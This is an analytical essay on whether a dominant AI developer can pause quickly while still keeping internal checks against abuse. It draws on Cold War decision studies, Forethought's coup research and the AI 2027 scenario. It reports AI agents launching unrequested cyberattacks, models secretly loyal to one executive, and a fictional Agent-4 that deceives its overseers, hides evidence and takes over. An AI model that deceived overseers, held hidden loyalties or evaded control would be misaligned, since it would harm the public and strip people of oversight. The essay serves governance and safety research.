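# Unified Command and Internal Checks in a Dominant AI Developer

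## What a dominant AI actor is and what is asked of it

A dominant AI actor is a company, state project or coalition so far ahead in artificial intelligence that no rival can soon match it. Its lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Leads matter in debates about AI safety because they might give a developer time to pause, meaning to deliberately halt or slow AI training or use in order to reduce risk. A developer may want to do this if it finds signs of danger in its own systems. If rivals keep working, each month of pause shortens the lead by roughly a month. A developer two years ahead could stop for eighteen months and still be first when it resumed, while one seven weeks ahead could lose its place before it finished a serious investigation.

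The single-leader safety argument holds that the arrival of very powerful AI is safer if one actor has a large lead, because that actor has time to pause. Its proponents usually worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Others worry about the humans in charge of that actor. They fear power concentration, in which very few people hold control that others cannot contest or reverse, and they want someone inside the organization who can say no. Both groups make demands on how the organization works internally, and it is not obvious that one organization can meet both sets of demands.

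### The forms it could take, and the leads that exist

A private company, a single government's project, or a consortium of several governments could become the dominant AI actor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can), ranks the company as the least likely of the three to keep its dominance. A company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, if it looks too strong. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold components for making chips until they received a copy of the model. A consortium would be even harder to dislodge because it could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain and would leave fewer hostile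 states outside.

That ranking concerns an extreme case, in which a project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological edge large enough for complete world domination. Forethought thinks this might happen if AI systems began to improve AI very quickly, but the note is explicitly tentative and leaves open how fast, sustained and concentrated such progress would be. An actor can be dominant with a much smaller advantage. The consortium is the form best placed to keep a lead, yet it least resembles a single decision-maker, because its member governments vote and quarrel, whereas a company has one chief executive and one payroll. One form may also turn into another. Forethought expects that a government would step in if a private project came first, resulting in a hastily assembled state project.

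No dominant AI actor exists in late 2026. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks how long each model holds the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen later models had taken the lead by June 2026, each holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

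The count is by model, which makes the lead look less stable than it is by company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days. Epoch also treats any gain as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error. But small gaps are still informative. On the scores that Epoch AI published for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, each with an error range more than ten points wide. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap between the two companies equaled about a week of progress.

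Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, set a rough outer limit on a lead, because every competitor can use them. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, according to Epoch AI. (The conversion between points and months is loose, since eight points would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.) Epoch AI's running collection of such comparisons, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2025 estimate of around three months and some longer lags on particular skills. In October 2026 the top open model for cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. So a developer may have a real lead in one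 field and hardly any in another.

Nothing from the autumn of 2026 suggests that one developer is pulling far ahead of the others. In November Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported that OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had come second on its Intelligence Index, and that Google had released another Gemini 4 model with a small gain over the one before. In another of the firm's rankings, recent models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek are within 20 points of one another, and each score has a margin of error of more than 20. Models also fall in the rankings quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on its release in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now lists it 61st of 240.

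These numbers almost entirely describe models that companies have released. A developer that kept its best system private could have a longer lead than any public index shows, and outsiders would find out late. Still, GPT-4's lead of nearly a year is the exception on record. The leads since then would allow a pause of weeks or months, and the single-leader safety argument is about an actor that has not yet appeared.

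### What could go wrong inside it

Such an actor could do harm through error, by honestly misjudging a danger, or through abuse, by using its power for its leaders' own ends. An error might occur if a project director took a clean test result as proof that a model was safe, approved it to run power stations, and later learned that the test had never covered the way the model fails. It would be abuse if the director ordered two trusted engineers to train the model to favour his political allies, then hid the change from his board.

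Honest error and abuse of position call for partly different remedies. A director who is honestly wrong would like to know it, so a well-informed colleague with a good argument may be enough to correct him. But if the director is abusing his position, he already knows what he is doing, so argument will not help and the colleague needs some power to block him.

Coherence is an organization's ability to reach one decision and have all its parts carry it out. If the director orders a halt to training on Monday and every team in every data centre has stopped by Tuesday, the project is coherent. It is less coherent if one laboratory carries on because it has a deadline on Friday. Coherence does not depend on whether the decision is good, so a coherent organization will carry out a bad order as quickly as it would a halt.

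Internal checks are people or bodies inside an organization with the knowledge and the power to question, delay or block its leaders. One example is a safety officer who sees all the test results and must approve every large training run. Secret projects often use compartmentalization, which limits each person's knowledge to what their own task requires. If it were applied strictly, the officer could still have the power to block a training run but lack the information to decide whether she should.

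External accountability is scrutiny and sanction by bodies outside the organization, such as auditors, courts, legislatures and the press. The line between internal checks and external accountability is not perfectly sharp. An embedded evaluator, for example, is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff but answers to someone outside the company.

### The leader as a single person

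People who discuss a dominant AI actor tend to write that "the leader" would notice a danger, weigh it and stop. This is the unitary-actor assumption, which treats an organization as if it were one person with one set of aims and beliefs. The standard criticism comes from the study of foreign policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) compared making this assumption to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The observer at first assumes that one player is following one plan. After several games, he might suspect that the player is really a loose alliance whose members each move their own pieces by routine, or a group who share the pieces and bargain over every move.

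Allison turned these suspicions into three models and applied each to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island.

In the rational-actor model, the United States was a single player that considered six options, from doing nothing to invading, and chose the one with the best expected consequences. It chose the blockade because that was firm without being an attack and left the next step to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

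In the organizational-process model, a government is a collection of large agencies with standing routines, and its leaders choose among the options those routines can produce. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a limited strike, but Air Force planners offered a massive bombardment instead, so they chose the blockade. The Navy then began running the blockade by its own manual.

In the bargaining model, which Allison called bureaucratic politics, officials with unequal power and responsibility for different departments compete to set policy. On this account, the blockade of Cuba resulted from their bargaining, and such a result may not be what any of them intended.

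The evidence behind the second model is the most relevant to an actor that hopes to stop on command. Air Force planners had classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", concluded that only extensive bombing would be enough, and never studied the limited strike in detail. On 21 October the general in charge of tactical air forces told Kennedy that he could promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts looked again and found that "mobile" meant a crew could take a missile down and reassemble it elsewhere in six days. They restored the limited strike as an option. The planners' mistake was an error in the sense given above, and it arose several levels below Kennedy.

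The Navy's conduct is relevant to coherence. The British ambassador suggested moving the line of ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think, and Kennedy agreed and had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, send the order. According to published accounts, the Navy protested and then complied. But Allison concluded from the reported position and time of the first boarding that the destroyers had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out, and that Kennedy had probably had to let one or more Soviet ships through to gain the time he wanted. When McNamara asked the chief of naval operations what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to cooperate, the admiral waved the book of Navy regulations at him and suggested that he go back to his office.

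Allison admitted that his version of the blockade line was somewhat speculative, since it rests on calculations about ship positions rather than on the orders themselves. The models also have critics. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work and argued that it neither explained the crisis nor fixed conceptual problems in the first edition. Allison himself did not want to abolish the unitary-actor assumption, which he thought was a productive shorthand for many purposes. Despite these objections, the modest lesson still holds that when somebody writes that a state or a company "would pause", there is a further question about which people would have to do what, and whether they would.

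Allison argues that leaders can order only what their organizations have already learned to do. In his account, the Russian tsar in 1914 could choose only between full mobilization and none, because the army had no routine for anything in between. The leaders of a dominant AI actor might have similarly few options if their staff had spent years learning to train ever larger models and had never rehearsed stopping.

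The Navy's admirals had the power to resist the president, but they used it to defend their own plan for the operation, which made a dangerous week harder for him to control. This kind of friction reduces coherence without adding scrutiny, so it should not count as an internal check. An organization can therefore be short of both coherence and scrutiny, which suggests that they are not simply two ends of one scale. It is harder to say whether an organization can have plenty of both, so that it can be trusted to stop and is also watched from within. No dominant AI actor exists, so the evidence has to come from organizations that resemble one in some respect: governments, nuclear forces, today's AI companies, and the high-reliability organizations that run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than their danger would suggest.

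## The case for a leader that decides as one

For a dominant AI actor to make the world safer by pausing, several things have to go right in order. The single-leader safety argument has six steps:

1. AI development reaches a stage at which a mistake could be catastrophic.
2. One actor gets there well ahead of everyone else.
3. It notices the danger.
4. It decides to stop.
5. Everyone in the organization obeys.
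6. Rivals do not catch up while it works on the problem.

How near the danger is, how long the lead is and how fast rivals move depend mostly on technology and competition. The organization itself has to notice the danger, decide what to do and get its members to obey the decision. Deciding and obeying require unity, but noticing the danger takes judgement, which unity does not provide.

### How a lead buys time

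Some people who run AI companies think the dangerous stage is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IFP, an American think tank, is more guarded. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thinks the resulting speed-up and its risks are less well understood.

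In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought suggests that the crucial time to slow down is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable. A developer with a long lead has less reason to hurry through that period than one with a rival close behind. So the United States might race less during that period if it moved faster beforehand. Merging all Western computing power into one project could lengthen the lead over China and leave more months for safety work later.

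Forethought has several doubts about merging American AI projects. China might merge its own projects in response, and if it did so more efficiently, the American lead could shrink. China might also try to hold the American project back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. Even with a bigger lead, slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. Teams inside a single project could also still race one another.

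The last two doubts concern the inside of the project, and they suggest that a merger could lengthen the lead but make the leader less able to use it. Forethought's best guess is that centralization is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, though it calls the question very unclear. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many people's estimates. Someone more worried about misalignment might accept more concentration of power in exchange for extra months of lead.

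### Noticing the danger takes judgement

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats evaluating risk and restraining development as separate requirements for building AI safely. An organization could be very good at stopping development but poor at knowing when to stop.

Timing is part of the difficulty. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In a 2026 paper that considers the interests of people alive today, the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full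 deployment. A leader who agreed with either of them would have to wait for the right moment to pause and recognize it when it came.

A leader also has to judge whether a pause is worth continuing. Carlsmith considers a simple model in which safe superintelligence would remove the ordinary risks people face. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilization or individual lives. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

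A chief executive whose staff obey every order is no better at estimating how quickly the risk is falling than one whose staff argue with her. Forethought points out that competitors have an incentive to scrutinize each other's systems, so a chief executive with no close competitor may be worse at estimating it, because she would lose their warnings.

### Deciding and obeying

Carlsmith calls the leader's strategy "burning a lead". One actor gets far enough ahead to slow down on its own and spend the time on safety without falling behind. The advantage over an agreement between rivals is that no other developer has to consent. In Carlsmith's words, "a single cautious actor can just do it". But the phrase also implies a unitary actor, in which nobody inside the organization has to consent either.

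His account of why a leader might want to stop rests on the same assumption. He imagines that your country and another could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. When the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. When it is not, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so you would probably do better to go slowly.

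A long lead puts the leader in something like the safer position for a while, because even a rival who rushes cannot arrive soon. But Carlsmith's "you" has one set of estimates, while a project's director, research heads, and investors or ministers may use quite different ones in the same calculation.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and policy proposals about AI, has suggested arrangements that would help a company carry out a halt. Its *How to pace the US frontier* favours rules that would encourage companies to put a named person in charge of responding to signs of misalignment, with the power to withdraw models from internal use. Companies might also need written plans for particular emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected, and internal governance strong enough to convince an outside assessor that staff would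 follow those plans.

Even willing staff might disagree about what a halt covers. A director who stops capabilities research but lets safety research continue has to distinguish the two, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to involve both. It raises this as a problem for regulators, who know less than the companies do, but a director who relies on reports from her research heads would face a milder version of the same problem. A ban on training would not stop all progress either. Companies allowed to use their chips only to serve customers might still prepare data for later training, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

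### What a slow decision costs

Alexander Hamilton defended having a single American president partly because one person can act faster than several. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows what that speed might be worth to an AI developer.

Suppose a developer notices a danger when its nearest rival is L months from reaching the same level of capability. It takes t months to agree on a halt and put it into effect. Each month of the pause then brings the rival one month closer, plus some extra erosion e, perhaps because the rival hires away frustrated researchers. The pause has to end when the rival arrives, so:

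t + (1 + e) × pause = L

usable pause = (L − t) / (1 + e)

With a lead of six months and e = 0.2, a one-month delay leaves 4.2 months for the pause and a three-month delay leaves 2.5.

The delay is harmful even if the developer keeps training while its leaders argue and so keeps its lead over the rival. The rival still gets closer to the level at which the danger begins, and the developer moves further past it.

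The cost of a slow decision depends heavily on the size of the lead. The table keeps e at 0.2.

| Lead when the danger appears | Usable pause after a one-month delay | Usable pause after a three-month delay | Share of the pause lost to the slower decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 months | none | all of it |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 2.5 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 9.2 months | 7.5 months | 18% |
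| 24 months | 19.2 months | 17.5 months | 9% |

The argument for quick, unified decisions is strongest for a developer that is barely ahead, as the leading companies are in 2026. A dominant developer with a two-year lead could spend a few months debating a decision internally and still be ahead, and the delay would be worthwhile if it improved the decision. The exception is a danger that is already doing harm. If a model is breaking into other people's computers, the developer should not take three months to switch it off, even with a two-year lead.

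The value of e is hard to know and could be negative. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. One way they follow is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and may slow down too.

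ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies kept building but waited longer to release new models, the lead would probably survive and might even grow. If a rival moved at half speed during the pause, e in the formula would be −0.5, and a six-month lead with a one-month delay would allow a ten-month pause. This is less comforting for a company whose nearest rival does most of its own research.

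A leader might also try to lower e. Amodei insists that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

The lead, L, can also differ from one capability to another. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much, and for how long. A rival might be two months behind at writing software and a year behind at biology, and the leader would need to know which gap mattered for the danger it had found.

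Carlsmith offers a rough limit for longer pauses. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate has a margin of error of five to 14 months, so the rival with a tenth could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. Progress might also slow during a pause, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

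Carlsmith concludes that burning a lead on safety could easily be inadequate on its own, because the leader has only as much time as its lead provides. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Burning some of the lead on safety is only the project's Plan C, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

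### When a pause fails

Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Carlsmith's worries include a political backlash with no gain in safety, and an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a period of restraint and later harms a society that has not adapted to it.

The most obvious loss for the leader is its lead. Suppose the developer with a six-month lead spends a month arguing about whether to stop and then stops for two, but one laboratory ignores the order and the safety team learns nothing useful. The rival is now 2.6 months from the dangerous level. If another alarm leads to another month of argument, only about six weeks remain for a second pause. The board members and officials who supported the first pause may also be unwilling to defend a second one. A director who doubts that her staff would obey therefore has a reason not to order a halt.

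### The same unity could serve a race

One objection is that unity speeds up a decision to race as much as a decision to stop. President Trump has opposed calls to slow down. In *AI slow down*, the journalist Sweta Kumari (2026) cites a Reuters report in which he says that "whoever wins AI wins". A national project that followed that view would be unlikely to pause, however long its lead.

Extra coherence helps a leader who wants to race, but it helps one who wants to stop more. AI companies are already training models, so if their leaders are deadlocked, the training usually continues. A race can also survive some disobedience, since a project that loses one team in ten is only a little slower. But a single team with enough chips can defeat a halt by continuing to train. If ten teams are each 95 percent likely to obey an order to halt, independently of one another, all ten will obey only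 about 60 percent of the time.

This answer works only where carrying on is the default, and an organization could choose a different default. It also doesn't account for the difference between carrying on and speeding up. Merging several companies' computing power and reorganizing their staff probably takes at least as much coordination as a halt, so a united leader could race much faster than a divided one. Coherence would also make an actor more dangerous if it didn't believe in the risk of misalignment and would rush ahead whatever anyone else did, and Carlsmith notes that some actors may be like this.

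The safety argument for a single leader therefore depends on both who leads and how well the organization obeys. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If the head of a united organization is unwilling to hold the model back, someone else needs enough power to require it.

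## The case for checks inside the leader

In most organizations, other people have some power to check the leader, even if no one planned it, because the leader needs them to carry out orders. A general needs soldiers, a minister needs civil servants, and the head of an AI company needs engineers. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist. AI could take this power away from them by doing their jobs. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper about how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

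### Why rulers have needed other people

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them in mature democracies. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to be loyal too.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview about the report, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most want to be on the winning side, and the plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes more believable. A minority of the army can take power this way even if the majority prefers the old government.

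Plotters who succeed still need the rest of society. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government, because many people were unhappy and the country could not function well without them.

Davidson also describes executive coups, in which a head of state gradually removes the courts, legislators and officials who could restrain him. His main example is Venezuela. A national AI project would make this kind of coup easier. A dominant company raises the possibility of a corporate coup, which he admits is more speculative because history offers few precedents.

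### How AI could make them unnecessary

The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, a level well beyond the systems of 2025. It identifies three risk factors.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader. This could happen without a conspiracy. Suppose a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers argue that further ethical limits would make the AIs less productive. The AI engineers would then carry out a legal but sinister request that a human engineer might refuse.

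Another risk is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. A chief executive could tell his AI engineers to build this into the next generation of models, and those models could build it into their successors. If the army later bought the models, its tests might miss the loyalty, which began in systems the army never saw. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025 it thought nobody could easily insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

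The last risk factor is exclusive access. AI researchers currently need the best models for their work, so many people know what those models can do. Once AI does the research, perhaps only a few executives or officials will still have access. They could use the models to plan a seizure of power, and could hide how capable the models are.

The report combines all three in a story set in 2030. The United States merges its most advanced AI development into one project under Dr. Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has his AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army deploys these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

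Reeves fears what other people will do with AI, and the same fear leads many people to want a cautious leader. Choosing a director who takes the dangers seriously would not by itself prevent this kind of abuse.

The story also shows how much formal checks depend on ordinary staff. A safety officer's veto over a training run works only if somebody would refuse to start the run without her approval. If all the engineers are AI systems that obey the director, he can start the run despite her veto.

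### Safeguards inside a project

Forethought wants AI developers to deliberately build in the obstacles that now exist because developers need human staff. AI systems would refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code that goes into a model. Research that used a lot of computing power could require approval from more people. Strong, independent boards would oversee the executives, and no small group of executives would have much better research models than employees on other teams and outside auditors.

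Some of the measures are mundane. Immediately after training, staff would take a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the numbers that determine its behaviour, and store it in several safe places. If anyone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. A designated team would also test the whole system by trying to insert a secret loyalty into a model or obtain a model without safeguards.

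Several of these measures would catch errors as well as abuse. An auditor who searches a model for loyalty to the chief executive might also find an aim nobody intended. If people on several teams can use the best model, more people can notice when it behaves strangely.

Many of the safeguards would also slow research, and it is hard to write rules that stop bad research but allow good research. For example, researchers testing whether an audit can detect a secret loyalty may have to train a model that has one. Forethought suggests letting such work go ahead but logging and reviewing it, or requiring several people to sign off first.

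An obvious objection is that a leader who wanted to seize power would start by removing the safeguards. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but replies that some measures cannot be changed without other people's consent. It also argues that many would-be abusers are opportunists who might use an easy opening but would not dismantle a working security system to create one. This seems plausible for an executive who is merely tempted, but it is less reassuring about someone like Reeves, who had very broad authority and believed he was preventing something worse.

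### Checks without competitors

A dominant actor would find safeguards easier to remove than a company with close rivals would. Customers can go elsewhere if a company with rivals keeps its best model to itself, but they have no alternative if there is only one project. In its earlier note on a single Western project, Forethought points out that such a project could still let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could have checks on its power. But these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and the project could reverse them more easily.

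Forethought leans against a single project in large part because it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful. There is only one American president, and Forethought also expects the government to be more closely entangled with one project than with several, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

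A single project would also be harder to audit. Forethought's coup report explains that outsiders would know far less than the project about how to create and detect secret loyalties. If the project audited itself, it would probably use its own AI systems, which might have the same secret loyalties. Several projects of similar ability could use their AI systems to monitor one another's.

Competition protects some checks much better than others. It gives companies a reason to sell access to their models and to expose each other's failures, but little reason to separate duties or wait for a second signature, and a company in a close race may drop both to save time. A dominant project could take the time for these slower checks, though nothing in the market would force it to keep them.

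Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either approach, a single project or several competing ones, matters more than the number of projects. It does not claim that every centralized project would be worse than every group of competitors. It also says its conclusion could be wrong, for example if only a central project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation failed to restrain racing between companies.

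### Two votes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an internal check operates at the leading AI company, OpenBrain. A model called Agent-4 does most of the company's research. In September 2027 safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, who have to decide whether to keep using the model.

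The story then splits. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 inside the company. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the safety researchers have nobody else to appeal to. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and good enough at office politics to keep alarming evidence from the committee. By 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone.

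In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The faction that wants to race is still strong, so OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. Instead, it cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and get enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but less useful, speeding up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

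In both endings of AI 2027, the same committee hears the same evidence, and the outcomes differ because two members switch sides. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the decision-makers stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Giving more people the power to say no therefore does not guarantee that a majority will do so.

OpenBrain loses its two-month lead by December because of the slowdown. It recovers because the president has shut down the projects of the five companies trailing it and sold it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The rival companies' leaders join the project, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty people, half executives and half officials, including the president.

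Some members of the committee fantasize about taking over the world, and the larger committee adopts rules much like the ones in the coup report. The full committee must approve any change to the document specifying how the AI should behave, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the models. In the 2028 election, the AI gives both main parties the same help, partly because some members are idealistic and partly because others fear a whistleblower. But the members still control a superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members could probably keep power indefinitely if they chose to.

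This is fiction, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the slowdown ending to the race ending but do not recommend it as a plan. They think it depends partly on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles.

### The dilemma

The worry about a dominant AI actor can be put as a short argument:

1. If nobody inside the actor can block its leaders, they can abuse their power, so the actor is unacceptable.
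2. If people inside can block its leaders, they can also block a pause.
3. If people inside can block a pause, nobody can rely on the actor to pause.
4. So no dominant actor is both acceptable and reliably able to pause.

The second step is the weak one, because people who can block some orders may not be able to block all of them. Suppose certain actions need the agreement of someone other than the director. These checks prevent abuse if every way to commit it requires at least one of those actions, and they leave the director free to pause if he or she can do so without taking any of them. The dilemma holds only if every set of checks that prevents abuse also leaves the director unable to pause without someone else's agreement.

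| Action | Could it serve abuse? | Does a pause need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing whom the next model obeys | Yes | No |
| Giving one executive unmonitored access | Yes | No |
| Supplying a model to the army | Yes | No |
| Stopping all training and all use | Rarely | Yes |
| Stopping everyone's use except the director's | Yes | No |
| Training a safer replacement | Yes | Sometimes |

A project could require several signatures for the first three actions and none for the fourth. The director could then stop everything on her own but could not secretly retrain the model. This rule makes stopping easier than proceeding, which shows that the dilemma is not logically necessary. Most of the approvals in the coup report follow this pattern, since they apply to dangerous developments and deployments.

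The last two rows are harder. A director could use a partial halt to seize power by withdrawing a model from everyone else in the name of safety while continuing to use it himself. Forethought expects leaders to ask for exclusive access on grounds such as security. The checks would therefore need to distinguish a halt that applies to everyone from one that exempts the person who ordered it.

A long pause may also require new work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to train a replacement for Agent-4, and anyone training a model could give it a secret loyalty. Reviewers would therefore need to approve that training, and if they disagreed, the company could pause but would make little use of the time.

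Giving a board or committee power over everything creates another problem. If the Oversight Committee must vote on halts as well as deployments, members who want to race can block either, and they might also dismiss a director who keeps calling halts. So the dilemma is strongest for checks that give people general power over the leader and weakest for checks on particular actions.

### Trusting a leader for a limited time

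One reply to the dilemma is to accept a leader with few internal checks, but only until the most dangerous period is over. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose a trusted leader would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from 20 to 10 percent and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 7 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the trade is worth making. It would not be if the risk from misalignment started at only 8 percent and the leader halved it.

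Even people who worry about coups disagree about how they compare with other dangers. Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after a takeover by AI itself, but he thinks additional work on coups is worth more than additional work on AI takeover because fewer people are doing it. Forethought would avoid a single AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks, and it accepts that centralization could reduce racing and leave more money for safety.

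The difficult part is enforcing the time limit. If the leader refuses to step down on the agreed date, someone has to remove her, and by then she may have an AI workforce that can operate without anyone else's cooperation. A limited term therefore still needs a check that works when the leader is at her most powerful.

*AI 2027* describes how such a term might end. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee could not keep so much power alongside a working democracy forever, because the public would eventually notice and demand it back. Members who wanted to give it up could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all its AI systems against Congress. But ambitious members might purge the others first, or members with crimes to hide might fear exposure if they lost control. The hopeful outcome depends on the committee staying divided, so a leader trusted for a limited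 time would still need some internal opposition.

### Having no dominant actor

Others conclude that no actor should dominate. Forethought does not think a single dominant project is inevitable, and suggests ways to prevent one. Outsiders could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its models. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of older ones. With these measures, Forethought thinks the risk of one project gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else could be very low, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

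The usual argument is that rivals in a close race would lose too much by pausing alone. OpenBrain's managers are interested in stopping Agent-4 in September 2027, but DeepCent is two months behind and they fear handing China the lead. If no one is far ahead, rivals have to agree to a long pause, and each has to believe that the others have stopped.

However, a large lead may make that agreement harder to reach, because an actor far enough ahead to pause may refuse to do so. In the ending where OpenBrain races, China falls three months behind and offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

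A leader's advantage can also fall between dominance and a close race. One of Forethought's proposals would require the leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that, every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms. Together, these figures imply that effective computing power doubles every four months and grows tenfold in about 13 months. Rivals could then be up to a year behind, which would leave the leader time to pause for several months.

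That calculation assumes research continues at its ordinary speed. If the rivals' own AI made their algorithmic research 20 times faster, they could close a tenfold gap in a little over a month. Once AI takes over the research, a limit that previously gave the leader enough time to pause might give it almost none.

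## The case for making it easy to stop and hard to proceed

One way out of the dilemma is to require several people to agree before a project takes a dangerous step, but to let any one of them stop it. Both kinds of rule already exist in other dangerous work. The two-person rule keeps anyone from launching a nuclear weapon alone, and some factories let any worker halt the production line.

How well this would work depends on how often the people involved are wrong, and on whether they are wrong at the same time.

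### How approval rules combine mistakes

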